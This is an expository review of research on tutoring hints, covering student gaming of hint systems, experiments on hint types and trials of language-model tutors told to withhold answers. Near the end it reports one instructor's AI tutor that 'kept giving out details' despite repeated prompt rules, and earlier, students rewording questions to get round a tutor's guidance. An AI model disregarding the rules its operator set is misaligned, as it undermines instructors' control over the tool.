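Sale and Muldner describe a 2011 analysis in which Muldner and colleagues used logs from the physics tutor Andes to estimate what a student learned from a particular hint, which an overall score doesn't show. The logs don't record whether a student knows a rule, so the researchers treated that knowledge as a hidden variable in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The network connected knowledge of each rule with the hints the student saw and the entries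 the student made. A learning algorithm estimated the probabilities from the logs.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such an estimate works. Suppose that students who know a rule apply it correctly 90% of the time, and that students who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. A group that didn't know the rule sees a hint, then gets the next relevant entry right 37.5% of the time. The chance that a student learned the rule from the hint is therefore 25%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375.

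The real estimate was also about 25%, for both high-level and bottom-out hints. Sale and Muldner conclude that neither type was very effective. However, the estimate is an average over everyone who saw a hint, including students who clicked past it or copied it. The average could be 25% even if bottom-out hints taught careful readers a great deal and copiers nothing. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande write in *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?* (2014) that some students explain the bottom-out hint to themselves but most just copy it.

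### Estimating how long a student thinks about the answer

In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) tried to distinguish students who read the hints carefully from those who just copied the answer. They argued that a student who clicks straight to the bottom-out hint may want a worked example, and that a tutoring system often provides no easier way to get one. Because a log doesn't record intentions, they estimated how long each student thought about bottom-out hints, regardless of why the student had requested them.

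A student can think about a hint before entering the answer, for a time K, or afterwards, for a time R. The quantity of interest is K + R, but the log records only the time between one action and the next. R is especially hard to isolate because it falls within the time recorded for the next step, mixed with the student's thinking about that step. Shih and colleagues estimated the two parts for each student as

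K = T₁ − E and R = T₂ − B

T₁ is the student's median time between receiving a bottom-out hint and entering the correct answer. E is the time needed to type an answer, estimated as the student's fastest answer on any step, usually about one second. T₂ is the student's median time for the next action after entering that correct answer. B is the student's median time for the first action on a step when the previous step needed no bottom-out hint. Subtracting B removes the time the student ordinarily spends thinking about a new step and typing, assuming that students reflect very little on answers they worked out themselves.

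Suppose a student typically takes 7 seconds to enter an answer after a bottom-out hint and has a fastest answer of 1 second, so K is 6. The next action typically takes 12 seconds, compared with 9 after an unaided step, so R is 3 and the total is 9 seconds. A student who copies the answer in 2 seconds and then takes the usual 9 seconds on the next step gets a total of 1 second. The method uses medians because students sometimes stop working, and the longest gap in the logs was more than 25 minutes.

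The data came from an earlier experiment by Aleven and Koedinger with the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. Students in the control group only had to enter answers, while the others also had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem. For the second group, Shih and colleagues could measure R more directly, as the time a student spent on the justification after a bottom-out hint minus the student's fastest justification time. Estimated thinking time correlated with adjusted gain, a measure of improvement from pre-test to post-test, at 0.48 among 18 control students and 0.41 among 19 students who had to justify their answers. In the control group, total time on task correlated with adjusted gain at only 0.23.

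These correlations are imprecise because there were so few students. Approximate 95% confidence intervals run from 0.02 to 0.77 for the control group and from −0.05 to 0.73 for the other group. Adjusted gain also gives great weight to students who started low. It divides the improvement by the pre-test score or the room for improvement, whichever gives the larger result, so a rise from 10% to 30% counts as 2 and a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 0.8. Correlations with the plain post-test score avoid this problem and were similar, at 0.53 and 0.38.

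Having to justify their answers didn't lead students to think longer about bottom-out hints over time. But some individuals changed, and among the 15 with enough data, those whose thinking time increased tended to have larger learning gains (a correlation of 0.38). *Examining Student Effort on Hint through Response Time Decomposition* examines a similar measure of effort in software that offers both written hints and video examples.

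### What students say while they work

Response times are an indirect measure of thinking, so some researchers have asked students to think aloud. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded ten physics students using Andes for two hours and looked at what they did whenever an entry turned red. Students who asked for a hint tended to learn something new or recall something they already knew. Those who kept trying without a hint tended not to learn anything or correct the mistake. Much of the learning concerned Andes's conventions for entering variables, not physics, and no second coder checked the researchers' judgements. Even so, the results suggest that avoiding hints can be as unproductive as abusing them.

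In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had ten students think aloud while solving chemistry problems with StoichTutor, a step-based tutor. The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming. Students spoke more during gaming, averaging 105 words per clip compared with 74 in the other clips. They also read out or restated what was on the screen more often, in 46% of gaming clips compared with 24% of the others. One student read a hint that suggested where to put the molecular weight and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

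Zhang, Kumar and colleagues conclude that gaming isn't simply a lack of effort, since these students were working hard to get past the step. They also report that students planned less while gaming, but the evidence for this is weak. Students planned in about 8 of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the other 78. The reported confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.54 to 0.55, is far too narrow for so few clips.

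### Why students who use more help may score lower

Struggling students ask for more help, so students who use more help can score lower even when the help works. In the invented example below, hints add 10 points to the score of any student who uses them, but weak students are much more likely to use them.

| | No hints | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strong students | 90 students, averaging 80 | 10 students, averaging 90 |
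| 100 weak students | 10 students, averaging 40 | 90 students, averaging 50 |
| Average of all 200 | 76 | 54 |

Students who used hints score 22 points lower on average than those who didn't, although the hints helped everyone who used them.

Something similar may have happened in the scatterplot classes. Students who talked more about the material with the teacher or a classmate had lower post-test scores, and the correlation was still −0.25 after adjustment for the pre-test and general achievement. Talking to a teacher probably did not itself harm learning. Baker and colleagues suggest that these students may have been asking for answers, or that teachers may have approached students they saw gaming.

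Adjusting for the pre-test, or comparing students with the same pre-test score, removes only the differences that the pre-test measures. It doesn't account for motivation or for how hard a student found a particular step. A conscientious student might think longer about hints and also learn more from everything else. Thinking time in the geometry study had almost no correlation with the pre-test, but this is weak evidence against prior knowledge as an explanation, because pre-test scores clustered near the bottom of the scale and could hardly distinguish between students.

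If the same students game the software however it is designed, their low scores may come from other characteristics they share rather than from gaming. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which features of the software, such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as traits such as interest in mathematics. In the Andes logs, by contrast, the student predicted gaming better than the problem did, and Muldner and colleagues found the same in logs from an algebra tutor. Both results could be right, because the 2009 study compared lessons with different designs, whereas problems within one tutor usually share an interface and a style of hint.

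Some newer detection methods adjust for context. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* reports that in experiments with an algebra tutor, gaming, as measured by a previously validated detector, was not associated with learning. The paper proposes instead to measure how far each student departs from normal behaviour in a given context. If nearly everyone clicks through the hints on a certain step, doing so is only weak evidence that a particular student tends to game.

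Randomly assigning students to different kinds of hint deals with the problem more directly, but the setting can change how students behave. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In the classrooms Baker observed, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. A laboratory experiment may therefore underestimate how often students would copy the same hints at school.

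### Gaming when the tutor is a language model

Copied answers can mislead software that estimates what a student knows, because a correct entry looks like evidence of knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) simulates copying by adding to student records three to five hint requests, half a second to a second apart, followed by a quick answer. It tests whether these records cause the software to overestimate the student's ability. In a real course, an overestimate could move the student on to harder material too soon.

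A student using a tutor based on a language model can ask for the answer instead of clicking through a sequence of hints. *SafeTutors* (2026) argues that the fluent, complete replies of such tutors make it easier than ever to get answers without reasoning, but it doesn't measure this.

Kobler and colleagues measured how students use AI tools in 500 conversations. In 400 of these, students used optional tools designed to guide them, mostly with questions and hints. The other 100 came from a computer science course with an unrestricted assistant. A language model rated whether students were exploring ideas or seeking answers, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings. Students were mainly seeking answers in 66.5% of the conversations with the guided tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant. When a tutor offered guidance, students ignored it in 49% of cases,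 reworded their question to get round it in 21% and asked outright for the answer in 18%.

The courses and tasks differed as well as the tools, so the gap between 66.5% and 92% doesn't isolate the effect of restricting a tutor. Two of the guided tools allow a closer comparison because students used them one after the other in the same biochemistry course. The first gave answers when students pressed for them. The second was designed to respond only with guiding questions until students showed they understood. Resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first and 0.33 with the second. The second tutor's strictness may have caused some of the resistance, but students used it later in the semester, when they were probably more tired and closer to exams.

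Seeking answers also includes more than gaming. The tool with the lowest score for exploration offered practice with past exam questions, and students largely used it as intended. Kobler and colleagues didn't measure learning, so their data can't show whether the students who asked for answers copied or studied them.

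## Experiments that vary the hints students receive

Researchers can't tell from logs what a student who copied an answer would have learned from a hint instead, because students choose their own help. Experimenters can estimate this better by deciding which kind of help each student can have.

### Hints without answers, and answers without hints

Sale and Muldner compared two versions of their algebra tutor in an experiment with 50 undergraduates, none of whom had taken a university mathematics course. The problems used letters instead of numbers, such as solving y = (a + x)b for x, and took three or four steps. Both versions marked each step as Andes does and let students continue only once it was right. In one version, the hint button showed the exact equation to enter. In the other, the button never showed the equation. The first click gave a general hint about undoing the outermost operation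 first, and the second named the operation and the variable, such as moving b to the other side by addition.

The analysis excludes three students who scored at least 95% on the pre-test and so had almost nothing left to learn, which leaves 47. The group with bottom-out hints averaged 26.2 out of 40 on the post-test, and the group with high-level hints averaged 28.1. After adjustment for pre-test scores, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.75).

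The groups, of 24 and 23 students, were too small for this result to show that the two kinds of hint are equally good. The unadjusted difference of 1.9 points has a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 4 points in favour of bottom-out hints to 8 points in favour of high-level hints. Scores had a standard deviation of about 10.5, so the data are consistent with an advantage of 0.4 standard deviations for bottom-out hints or nearly 0.8 for high-level hints. Adjusting for the pre-test would move the interval closer to zero, but probably wouldn't exclude a difference that matters to a teacher. An experiment needs about 100 students per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations four times out of five. The hints also differed less than their names suggest, because a student who has just read that b moves across by addition only has to write the equation down.

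The number of hints had a more positive relationship with learning in the high-level group than in the bottom-out group (p = 0.022 for the interaction). In the regression, which adjusts for the pre-test, ten more high-level hints went with a post-test score 0.3 points lower, and ten more bottom-out hints with a score 3.7 points lower. Sale and Muldner describe a positive relationship for high-level hints and almost none for bottom-out hints. That fits the raw gains, but students who start with low scores both need more hints and have more room to improve, which can make hints look more helpful than they are.

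The difference between the two relationships is still only a correlation, because the experimenters chose the type of hint but students chose how many to request. A student in a hurry has reason to request an answer but little reason to request a high-level hint. The heavy users of bottom-out hints may therefore have included more hurried students, who would have learned less from any hint. When students asked for a hint after entering a step, they had waited an average of 6.3 seconds in the group whose hints gave the answer and 17.6 seconds in the other group. This could mean that high-level hints encourage thinking, or just that students saw less point in asking for them.

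*Contextual factors affecting hint utility* (Inventado, Scupelli and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger trial in ASSISTments, an online system for school mathematics homework. Students were randomly assigned to receive either full hint sequences or only the answers for the first three problems of an assignment on the slope of a line. From the fourth problem on, everyone had hint sequences. Among 289 students who did the assignment during the school year, the median share of correct answers was 67% with early hints and 59% with answers only. Among 390 students who did it over the summer, the medians were 64% and 60%, and the difference was not significant.

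The school-year result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because ASSISTments marks a problem wrong when a student asks for help. The score therefore partly measures how often students ask. The answer-only group asked for help on a median of one problem and the other group on none, which could have lowered the answer-only group's score even if both groups had learned the same amount. Students in both groups needed a median of eight problems to get three right in a row, the system's standard for mastery. There was no separate post-test.

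Inventado and colleagues suggest that hints made less difference in summer because the summer students already knew more. They were in grades nine and ten, working on a topic from grade eight, whereas most of the school-year students were in grade eight. This is plausible, but the two samples also differed in schools and deadlines.

### Human tutors who prompt instead of telling

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, had 11 tutors each help one eighth-grade student with a text about the circulatory system. A week later, each tutor worked with a different student and was told to withhold explanations and feedback and instead use prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" Explanations fell from an average of 327 statements per session to 7, while sessions still lasted 1.8 hours.

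Both groups learned about the same amount. On four kinds of post-test question, the students who had ordinary tutoring scored 64%, 45%, 35% and 31%, and the prompted students scored 65%, 46%, 33% and 41%. None of the differences was significant. Like Sale and Muldner's experiment, this one can't establish that the two methods work equally well, because each group had only 11 students and they weren't randomly assigned.

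A more detailed analysis suggests that telling students an answer may help mainly when the test asks for that answer. In the ordinary sessions, nine tutors happened to state the answers to some of the test questions. Their students earned 75% of the available points on those questions, compared with 44% for the students whom the same tutors only prompted. Since overall scores were similar, the prompted students must have made up the difference on questions whose answers no tutor had given away.

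The prompted students had another source of information, because they could still read the text. They made about 100 reading statements per session, compared with 12 in ordinary tutoring. Their post-test scores also correlated strongly with reading ability, at 0.65 to 0.86, while the highest correlation under ordinary tutoring was 0.31. Prompting left students to find the explanation themselves, which may put weak readers at a disadvantage. Nearly three quarters of the prompts also contained subject matter, as in "What do you think a septum is?"

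*A Study of Feedback Strategies in Foreign Language Classrooms and Tutorials* (Ferreira, Moore and Mellish, 2007) analysed how teachers responded to students' mistakes in recordings of 19 Spanish classes and five individual tutorials. The study was observational, so the teachers chose how to respond. In class, they gave the answer or pointed out the error 62% of the time and prompted the student to correct it 24% of the time. Students then produced the correct form after 84% of the prompts and 63% of the given answers.

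In the tutorials, the corresponding rates were almost equal, at 74% and 71%. But teachers hardly ever used prompts for pronunciation errors, and students usually corrected these after hearing the right sound. When pronunciation errors are excluded, the rates were 77% after prompts and 43% after teachers gave the answer, much like the 84% and 46% in class.

Sale and Muldner cite this study as evidence that prompts are better for learning, but Ferreira and colleagues measured only whether the student said the correct form within the next three turns. Students have to reply to a prompt, but they don't need to repeat a correct form that the teacher says in passing, and those who do may only be echoing the teacher. Teachers may also have prompted when they thought the student knew the answer. The category of given answers also includes cases in which the teacher only repeated the student's error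 in a questioning tone, which shows where the mistake is but not how to correct it.

### Getting students to explain what they have read

A teacher can also reveal information and then ask the student to explain it. Chi and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment that tested this with a similar text on the circulatory system. A tutor prompted 14 students to explain the text as they read, while 10 others read it twice without prompts. The students who explained the text scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the post-test. Their advantage was larger on the harder questions, which required students to make inferences or apply the material to health. Both groups had the same information, so this is fairly direct evidence that explaining helps students learn from material they already have. It supports the idea that a bottom-out hint can serve as a worked example if the student thinks it through.

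Experiments have given conflicting results on whether students need to produce the explanation themselves. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* summarises two experiments on transfer. Brown and Kane found in 1988 that children transferred more from explanations they produced themselves, spontaneously or when prompted, than from explanations an experimenter supplied. Lovett found the opposite, especially on problems that differed most from the practice problems, and attributed this to the higher quality of the experimenter's explanations. In Lovett's data, students who worked out the key inferences gained as much as those who read them. Both results could be right if students benefit from explaining for themselves only when they can do it well. That would favour self-explanation for material that students can explain well and supplied explanations for harder material.

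### Who decides when help appears

Other experiments keep the hints the same but vary when students see them. *Hints* (Razzaq and Heffernan, 2010) compared hints on request with hints that appeared after every error, using an earlier version of ASSISTments. Each eighth-grade student worked on four problems on one topic with hints on request and four on another with automatic hints. The researchers randomised the order of the topics and conditions. Both kinds of hint sequence ended with the answer.

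The 61 students who completed both parts improved by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and 4.1 points with automatic hints (p = 0.04). Each test had only four questions, so these gains amount to about half a question and a sixth of a question. The effect size was 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.74. The experiment took one class period, and the students had used hints on request all year, whereas automatic hints were new to them.

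One possible explanation is that an automatic hint interrupts a student who was about to find the mistake alone. If so, automatic help should work better when the software waits until the student is unlikely to recover. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) studies a logic tutor that does this by predicting when a student needs help and then offering a partially worked step. The student still has to complete the step, and can't reliably trigger a hint without making unproductive moves. Students with these hints made fewer rapid hint requests than a control group, which is evidence of less gaming but doesn't by itself show that they learned more.

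A stricter way to prevent gaming is to withhold all help until students finish a problem set. In *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in which 779 students worked on the same algebra problems in nine half-hour sessions. One group learned at once whether each answer was right, could try again, and could request three hints: the first step, a worked example of a similar problem, and the full solution. The other group submitted one answer per problem and received feedback and access to hints only at the end of each problem set, so they couldn't guess repeatedly or copy answers from hints while they worked.

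This also meant that nobody in the second group could show a tendency to game. Vanacore and colleagues therefore used information from before the trial, such as test scores and how fast students had completed the tests, to estimate how much each student would have gamed with immediate help. For students in the first group, the researchers could also use the gaming recorded in the logs. They then compared similar students across the two groups.

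Immediate help raised post-test scores by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations among the quarter of students least prone to gaming. The estimate fell to 0.09 and 0.03 in the next two quarters, and to −0.02 among the students most prone to gaming. The statistical model gave a 93% probability that the benefit declines as the tendency to game increases. An effect of −0.02 is practically zero, so the data suggest that immediate help did little or nothing for the students most prone to gaming. They give weaker support to Vanacore and colleagues' suggestion that students who game may benefit from delayed help.

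The trial also helps to show whether gaming itself causes low scores, which is unclear from logs. Among students with immediate help, each additional unit of the estimated tendency to game was associated with a post-test score 0.48 standard deviations lower. Among students with delayed help, who had little opportunity to game, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, about three quarters as large. This suggests that most of the disadvantage comes from other characteristics of students who tend to game. These estimates are uncertain, and they may partly reflect a difference between strong and weak students, because low scores on the state mathematics test were among the strongest predictors of gaming.

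The trial can't isolate the effect of hints because it delayed hints and verdicts together. *Fully Latent Principal Stratification With Measurement Models* (2023) reports that an earlier analysis found little or no average effect of immediate feedback on state test scores. But a small average effect can hide a benefit for some students.

Using hints often is also different from gaming. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) applies a related method to a trial of algebra software. Students who requested many hints had lower scores, but the analysis gave a 75% probability that they benefited more from the software than students who requested few. Removing hints from everyone who uses them often might therefore take them from the students who need them most.

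### How finely to divide the guidance

Tutors also differ in how much reasoning they leave to the student between responses. Answer-based programs respond only to the final answer, while step-based programs such as Andes respond to each step. Substep-based programs discuss the reasoning within a step, usually in a typed dialogue, and a human tutor can step in at any moment. In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that human tutoring raised scores by about two standard deviations. One explanation was that students always learn more when the tutor responds to smaller pieces of their reasoning.

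VanLehn's 2011 talk on intelligent tutoring systems (ITS), *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, presented a review that tested this idea. Each cell of the table gives the average advantage in learning, in standard deviations, of the row's tutoring over the column's alternative. Brackets give the number of results in each average.

| Tutoring | Over no tutoring | Over answer-based | Over step-based | Over substep-based |
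|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 (165) | – | – | – |
| Step-based | 0.76 (28) | 0.40 (2) | – | – |
| Substep-based | 0.40 (26) | 0.32 (6) | 0.16 (11) | – |
| Human | 0.79 (10) | −0.04 (1) | 0.21 (10) | −0.12 (5) |

VanLehn concluded that learning improves as guidance gets finer, but only up to the level of individual steps, and called this the interaction plateau. When a tutor marks a whole solution wrong, the error could be anywhere in a long chain of reasoning, and one hint may not be enough for the student to reach the answer. When the feedback is on a single step, the chain is usually short enough for the student to find the error or complete the reasoning alone.

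The comparisons with no tutoring come from different studies, so they don't give a reliable ranking. They put substep-based tutoring well below step-based tutoring, at 0.40 versus 0.76, yet substep-based tutoring did slightly better when researchers compared the two directly. The evidence for the plateau is fairly good, because only three of the 21 direct comparisons between step-based and finer-grained tutoring found a statistically reliable difference. The advantage of tutoring on steps over tutoring on final answers is less certain, because it rests on only two direct comparisons and the indirect evidence. Step-based tutors also give both verdicts and hints on each step, so the review can't separate the benefit of judging steps from the benefit of revealing them.

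Three small experiments compared two versions of the Andes software with matched content. When a student made a conceptual error, Andes explained the concept in about a paragraph of text, while Andes-Atlas covered the same points by asking questions. The dialogue never produced a reliable advantage, and in one experiment the text did slightly better. Another seven experiments compared human tutors, two dialogue programs and written explanations of each missing or incorrect step. All of them usually worked equally well, and better than reading a textbook. However, human tutors did better than the written explanations when students who had not yet taken physics used material written for students who had. This was probably because a single step was too large for these beginners to complete alone.

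Above the level of steps, what a tutor asks may matter more than how often it asks. VanLehn describes a physics tutor, Cordillera, that could either ask the student for the next step or state it. The developers first had it do one or the other at random with 64 students, then used reinforcement learning to learn which choices led to larger learning gains. Another 29 students used the resulting version and gained 0.84 standard deviations more than the first group. Some of this difference may have other causes, because the groups used the tutor at different times. Still, the result suggests that neither asking nor telling is best at every step, as the assistance dilemma predicts.

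The most striking evidence of transfer comes from guidance on how to approach a problem. Pyrenees, another tutor that VanLehn describes, made students follow an explicit strategy: choose an unknown quantity, find a principle that contains it, write the equation, and repeat for any new unknowns. One group learned probability with Pyrenees and another with Andes, which let students choose their own strategy. The Pyrenees group scored 1.17 standard deviations higher on the probability post-test. Both groups then studied physics with Andes, without instruction in the strategy, and the Pyrenees group finished 1.28 standard deviations ahead. It was already 0.69 ahead on the physics pre-test, which students took after an introduction to the material but before using the tutor. The two programs also had different interfaces, so the strategy may not account for the whole difference.

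## Trials of AI tutors that withhold answers

A tutor based on a language model composes its replies during the conversation, whereas the designers of conventional tutoring software write every hint in advance. The model's prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the student's first message, largely determines what the tutor reveals. Adding an instruction not to give the answer takes almost no effort, and several trials have tested whether tutors with such an instruction help people learn.

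### A chatbot and a guided tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes in grades nine to eleven had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

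The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. One group had its textbook and notes. Another had laptops with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but was instructed to guide students without giving the full solution. Both programs used OpenAI's GPT-4. The table gives scores out of 100. The score for each AI group is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the program.

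| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher. GPT Tutor therefore avoided most or all of the harm, but there is no sign that it taught students more than the textbook did. But students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

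Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so copying a correct answer earned marks, as it does for students who game a tutoring system. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. They also seem to have copied its mistakes without checking. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to spot.

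### Correct answers or withheld answers

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts for one problem, which is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The GPT Base prompt contains the problem and instructs GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. The GPT Tutor prompt instructs GPT-4 to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible and to give more if the student still struggles. A hint may include the next step but never the full solution.

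GPT Tutor's prompt also contains the correct solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. Teachers added notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3, and how to respond to them. GPT Base's prompt contains none of this. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The trial therefore compares an often mistaken tutor that gives answers with a well-informed tutor that withholds them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding.

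A further analysis helps to separate the two differences. Bastani and colleagues estimated how each program's effect varied with GPT Base's error rate on a problem. Their estimates imply that, on problems GPT Base always solved correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. GPT Tutor's large advantage in practice scores therefore seems to come from having the right answers.

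The exam results follow a different pattern. For the same problems, the estimated effect on exam scores is −3.5 points for GPT Base and +2.9 for GPT Tutor. This 6.4-point gap is no smaller than the overall gap of 5 points, so GPT Base's mistakes probably don't explain why its students did worse on the exam. The estimates are rough, and neither effect alone is statistically distinguishable from zero. But they suggest that newer, more accurate chatbots would raise practice scores further without removing the harm to exam scores.

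Even if accuracy isn't the explanation, withholding solutions may not be either. GPT Tutor also asked students to show their work and used the teachers' notes to diagnose their mistakes, each of which could help a student learn. A cleaner experiment would give both tutors the same solutions and notes, and change only whether they may reveal the answer.

### Guiding questions compared with explanations

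*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) comes closer to directly testing guiding against telling. It compares a Socratic tutor, which responds to errors with follow-up questions, with conditions in which participants received only explanations. The Socratic tutor led participants to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%).

The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on later questions that applied what participants had practised. The researchers had predicted no benefit when they registered the study, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). All groups improved by similar amounts on an objective that the tutoring hadn't covered. These results are modest evidence that guiding questions improve near transfer, but they give no reason to expect broader gains in reasoning.

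### Tutoring by LearnLM in British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, compares two kinds of help that withhold the answer. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools in the United Kingdom. When a student in the control group got the first question of a study unit wrong, the platform showed a static hint, a short message written in advance for that mistake. Students in the other group chatted with a tutor instead.

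The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM's prompt explained the correct answer, described the student's probable misconception and included the instruction "Do not give the student the answer." Human tutors checked each LearnLM message before the student saw it and approved 74% without changes.

| Help after a mistake | Same question, second attempt | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
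|---|---|---|---|
| Static hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of transfer, because the next unit covered a new topic that built on the previous one. Supervised LearnLM beat static hints by 10 percentage points on this measure, compared with 28 points when students retried the question they had just discussed. Some of the success on second attempts may reflect guessing rather than understanding. LearnLM's prompt allowed it to send students back to the lesson as soon as they named the correct option, and with four options, students could find it by guessing a few times in the chat.

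Results for LearnLM and human tutors on the next unit differed by 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), so they may have been equally effective. The trial gives better evidence that an interactive conversation is more useful than a single hint. It provides little evidence about whether tutors should withhold answers, because no group could get answers freely.

### Instructor-designed AI at 19 universities

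*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. The trial ran for three terms, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or a term later. Control students could still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial measured the effect of adding a designed tool to students' usual AI use.

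The outcome was the score on supervised exams in which students couldn't use AI. The researchers compared each class's change from earlier terms with the change in control classes. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the analysis of class averages (0.02 to 0.51). They had no detectable effect on engagement or satisfaction. After registering their plan, the researchers decided to exclude ten course offerings whose exams didn't reliably prevent AI use. This was sensible, since AI help would inflate the scores, but it gave them some extra freedom in the analysis.

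The result doesn't show that withholding answers caused the gain. Of 30 classes that used the tools, 19 had some form of Socratic coaching, typically a tutor that withheld final answers or refused to write graded code. But 18 had tools for practice and exam preparation, including a tool that generated new problems and revealed worked answers on request. Other tools offered simulated job interviews, business games or help with course logistics, and the average class combined three such functions. The trial was too small to compare these designs.

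Li and colleagues also write that most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. These tutors delay the answer rather than withhold it, and students who have tried a problem may be more likely to study the solution. Some instructors had trouble getting the tutor to follow their rules. One changed the prompt several times, but the tutor "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions."

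Li and colleagues attribute their positive result mainly to letting instructors design tools for their own students. But GPT Tutor, which also relied on solutions and notes from teachers at the school, produced no gain on the exam. Other differences between the trials could explain the results. The Turkish students were younger, used the program in four sessions instead of over a whole term, and had no choice of tools.

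### When students choose how to use a chatbot

Students can also benefit from a chatbot that hasn't been told to withhold anything. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the others could use only traditional resources such as websites and the library. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

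Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, their advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cheating may account for about a fifth of the first result, because more students in the AI group broke the rule against using outside help on the test. Neither supervisors nor students reported violations in the second session. These results are especially useful because few studies of AI tutors measure transfer or what students remember later, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*

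This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Turkey. Bastani and colleagues tested problem-solving skills, and GPT Base could do the practice meant to build those skills. In the experiment with undergraduates, the tests covered facts and concepts. The chatbot could write the essay for students, but when it explained gene editing, it gave them material they still had to remember and apply.

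A research assistant read the students' chat logs and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | First essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
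| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work submitted much better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Their test scores show the same pattern, but these results are very uncertain. If about half of the students could use AI and about two thirds of those did, 9% of the users is only about six people. The students also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who delegated the essay may have been less interested in the topic from the start. The table therefore can't show that using AI as a tutor caused the lasting gains.

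The same problem affects other studies that group people by how they used the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which Contractor and Reyes cite, participants who asked an AI for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports that statistics students who used a language model in a guided way scored 16 points higher on an unaided quiz than those who used it without restrictions (p = 0.079), although the guided users had no consistent advantage during assisted practice.

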